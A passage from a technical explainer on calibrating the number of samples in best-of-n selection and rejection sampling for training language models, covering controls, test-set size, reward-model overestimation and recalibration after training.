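The case for uneven budgets is stronger when a developer keeps every answer that passes a correctness check. Sixteen samples yield an average of eight correct answers for a problem the model solves half the time, but only 0.8 for one it solves 5% of the time. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) sets the number of samples for each prompt partly by how often the model solves it. This method, the only one here designed for training, aims to make the training updates less noisy, since a prompt with very few accepted answers gives an erratic estimate of how the model should change.

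A better way of choosing an answer can matter more than varying the number of samples. In *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026), best-of-3 and best-of-5 often did worse than a single answer on MATH and GSM8K. The paper's adaptive method did better, but in two of its results it used an average of 7.88 and 7.69 samples out of a maximum of 8. Since the number of samples barely varied, most of the improvement probably came from the method's different way of choosing among answers.

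### Training on randomly chosen answers

All these methods evaluate the selected answers. To find out whether selection improves a model trained on those answers, a developer has to train one. The companion code to Lambert's textbook does this with GSM8K problems. It generates, scores and stores the answers once, then trains separate copies of the model on different selections from them.

Each selection method has its own random control. One copy learns from the top-scoring answer to each prompt, and its control learns from a random answer to each prompt. Another copy learns from the top-scoring answers overall, and its control learns from the same number of answers drawn at random from the whole store. The second method needs a separate control because it also favours easier prompts.

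The same stored answers can be used to test several values of n. With 64 answers per prompt, a developer can train four copies of the model: one on a single random answer (n = 1), one on the best of 4 random answers, one on the best of 16, and one on the best of all 64. The better judge then scores one answer from each copy on each new prompt. This takes four training runs but no extra sampling of training answers, and it directly measures how n affects the trained model. Lambert also suggests varying the temperature and trying a smaller model, to see whether selection is making up for weak answers or only choosing among good ones.

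Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two values of n takes a large test set. With 1,000 test questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points if the mistakes at each n are independent. If best-of-16 and best-of-64 differ by less than that, the developer might as well use 16.

### When the calibrated n is wrong

The better judge may share the reward model's errors. In the worked example where half of the error variance comes from a preference for long answers, suppose the judge has the same preference but no other error. Its scores would show a gain of 1.87 at n = 16 when the true gain is 1.25. If long answers eventually became worse, its scores might not show the decline at all.

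WebGPT's second reward model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but its researchers expected it to overestimate quality at large enough n, because selection would eventually exploit its errors too. Human preferences can also miss what matters, as OpenAI's post acknowledges. A second judge from a different model family, plus a few hundred human comparisons at the chosen n, would catch the larger failures.

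Average accuracy at a single n can also hide opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose best-of-32 lowers accuracy by 17 points on short Python problems, which make up 10% of a dataset, and raises it by 3 points on the rest. The average still rises by 1 point. Plotting a separate curve for each kind of task would reveal the problem, and the developer could then use a small n for code and a larger one elsewhere.

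The n that gives the best selected answers may not give the best trained model, because fine-tuning teaches the model any consistent biases in those answers, and a smaller n lets the same sampling budget cover more prompts. The n at which measured answer quality peaks is a sensible initial upper limit, since above it the training answers get worse on average. Comparing models trained with different values of n can then show whether a smaller n does as well.

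Finally, a calibration is no longer valid once the model changes. Suppose the peak is at n = 64 and the developer trains on best-of-16 answers. If the new model imitates them perfectly, its own best-of-4 is equivalent to best-of-64 from the original, so the peak has moved to n = 4. After another round at n = 4, any further selection with the same reward model would make the answers worse. Real training is less exact, but a developer who keeps using n = 16 because it worked in the first round could go well past the peak in the second. New sampling settings, a retrained reward model or a different mix of prompts can also move the peak, so the developer needs a new set of pools after any such change.
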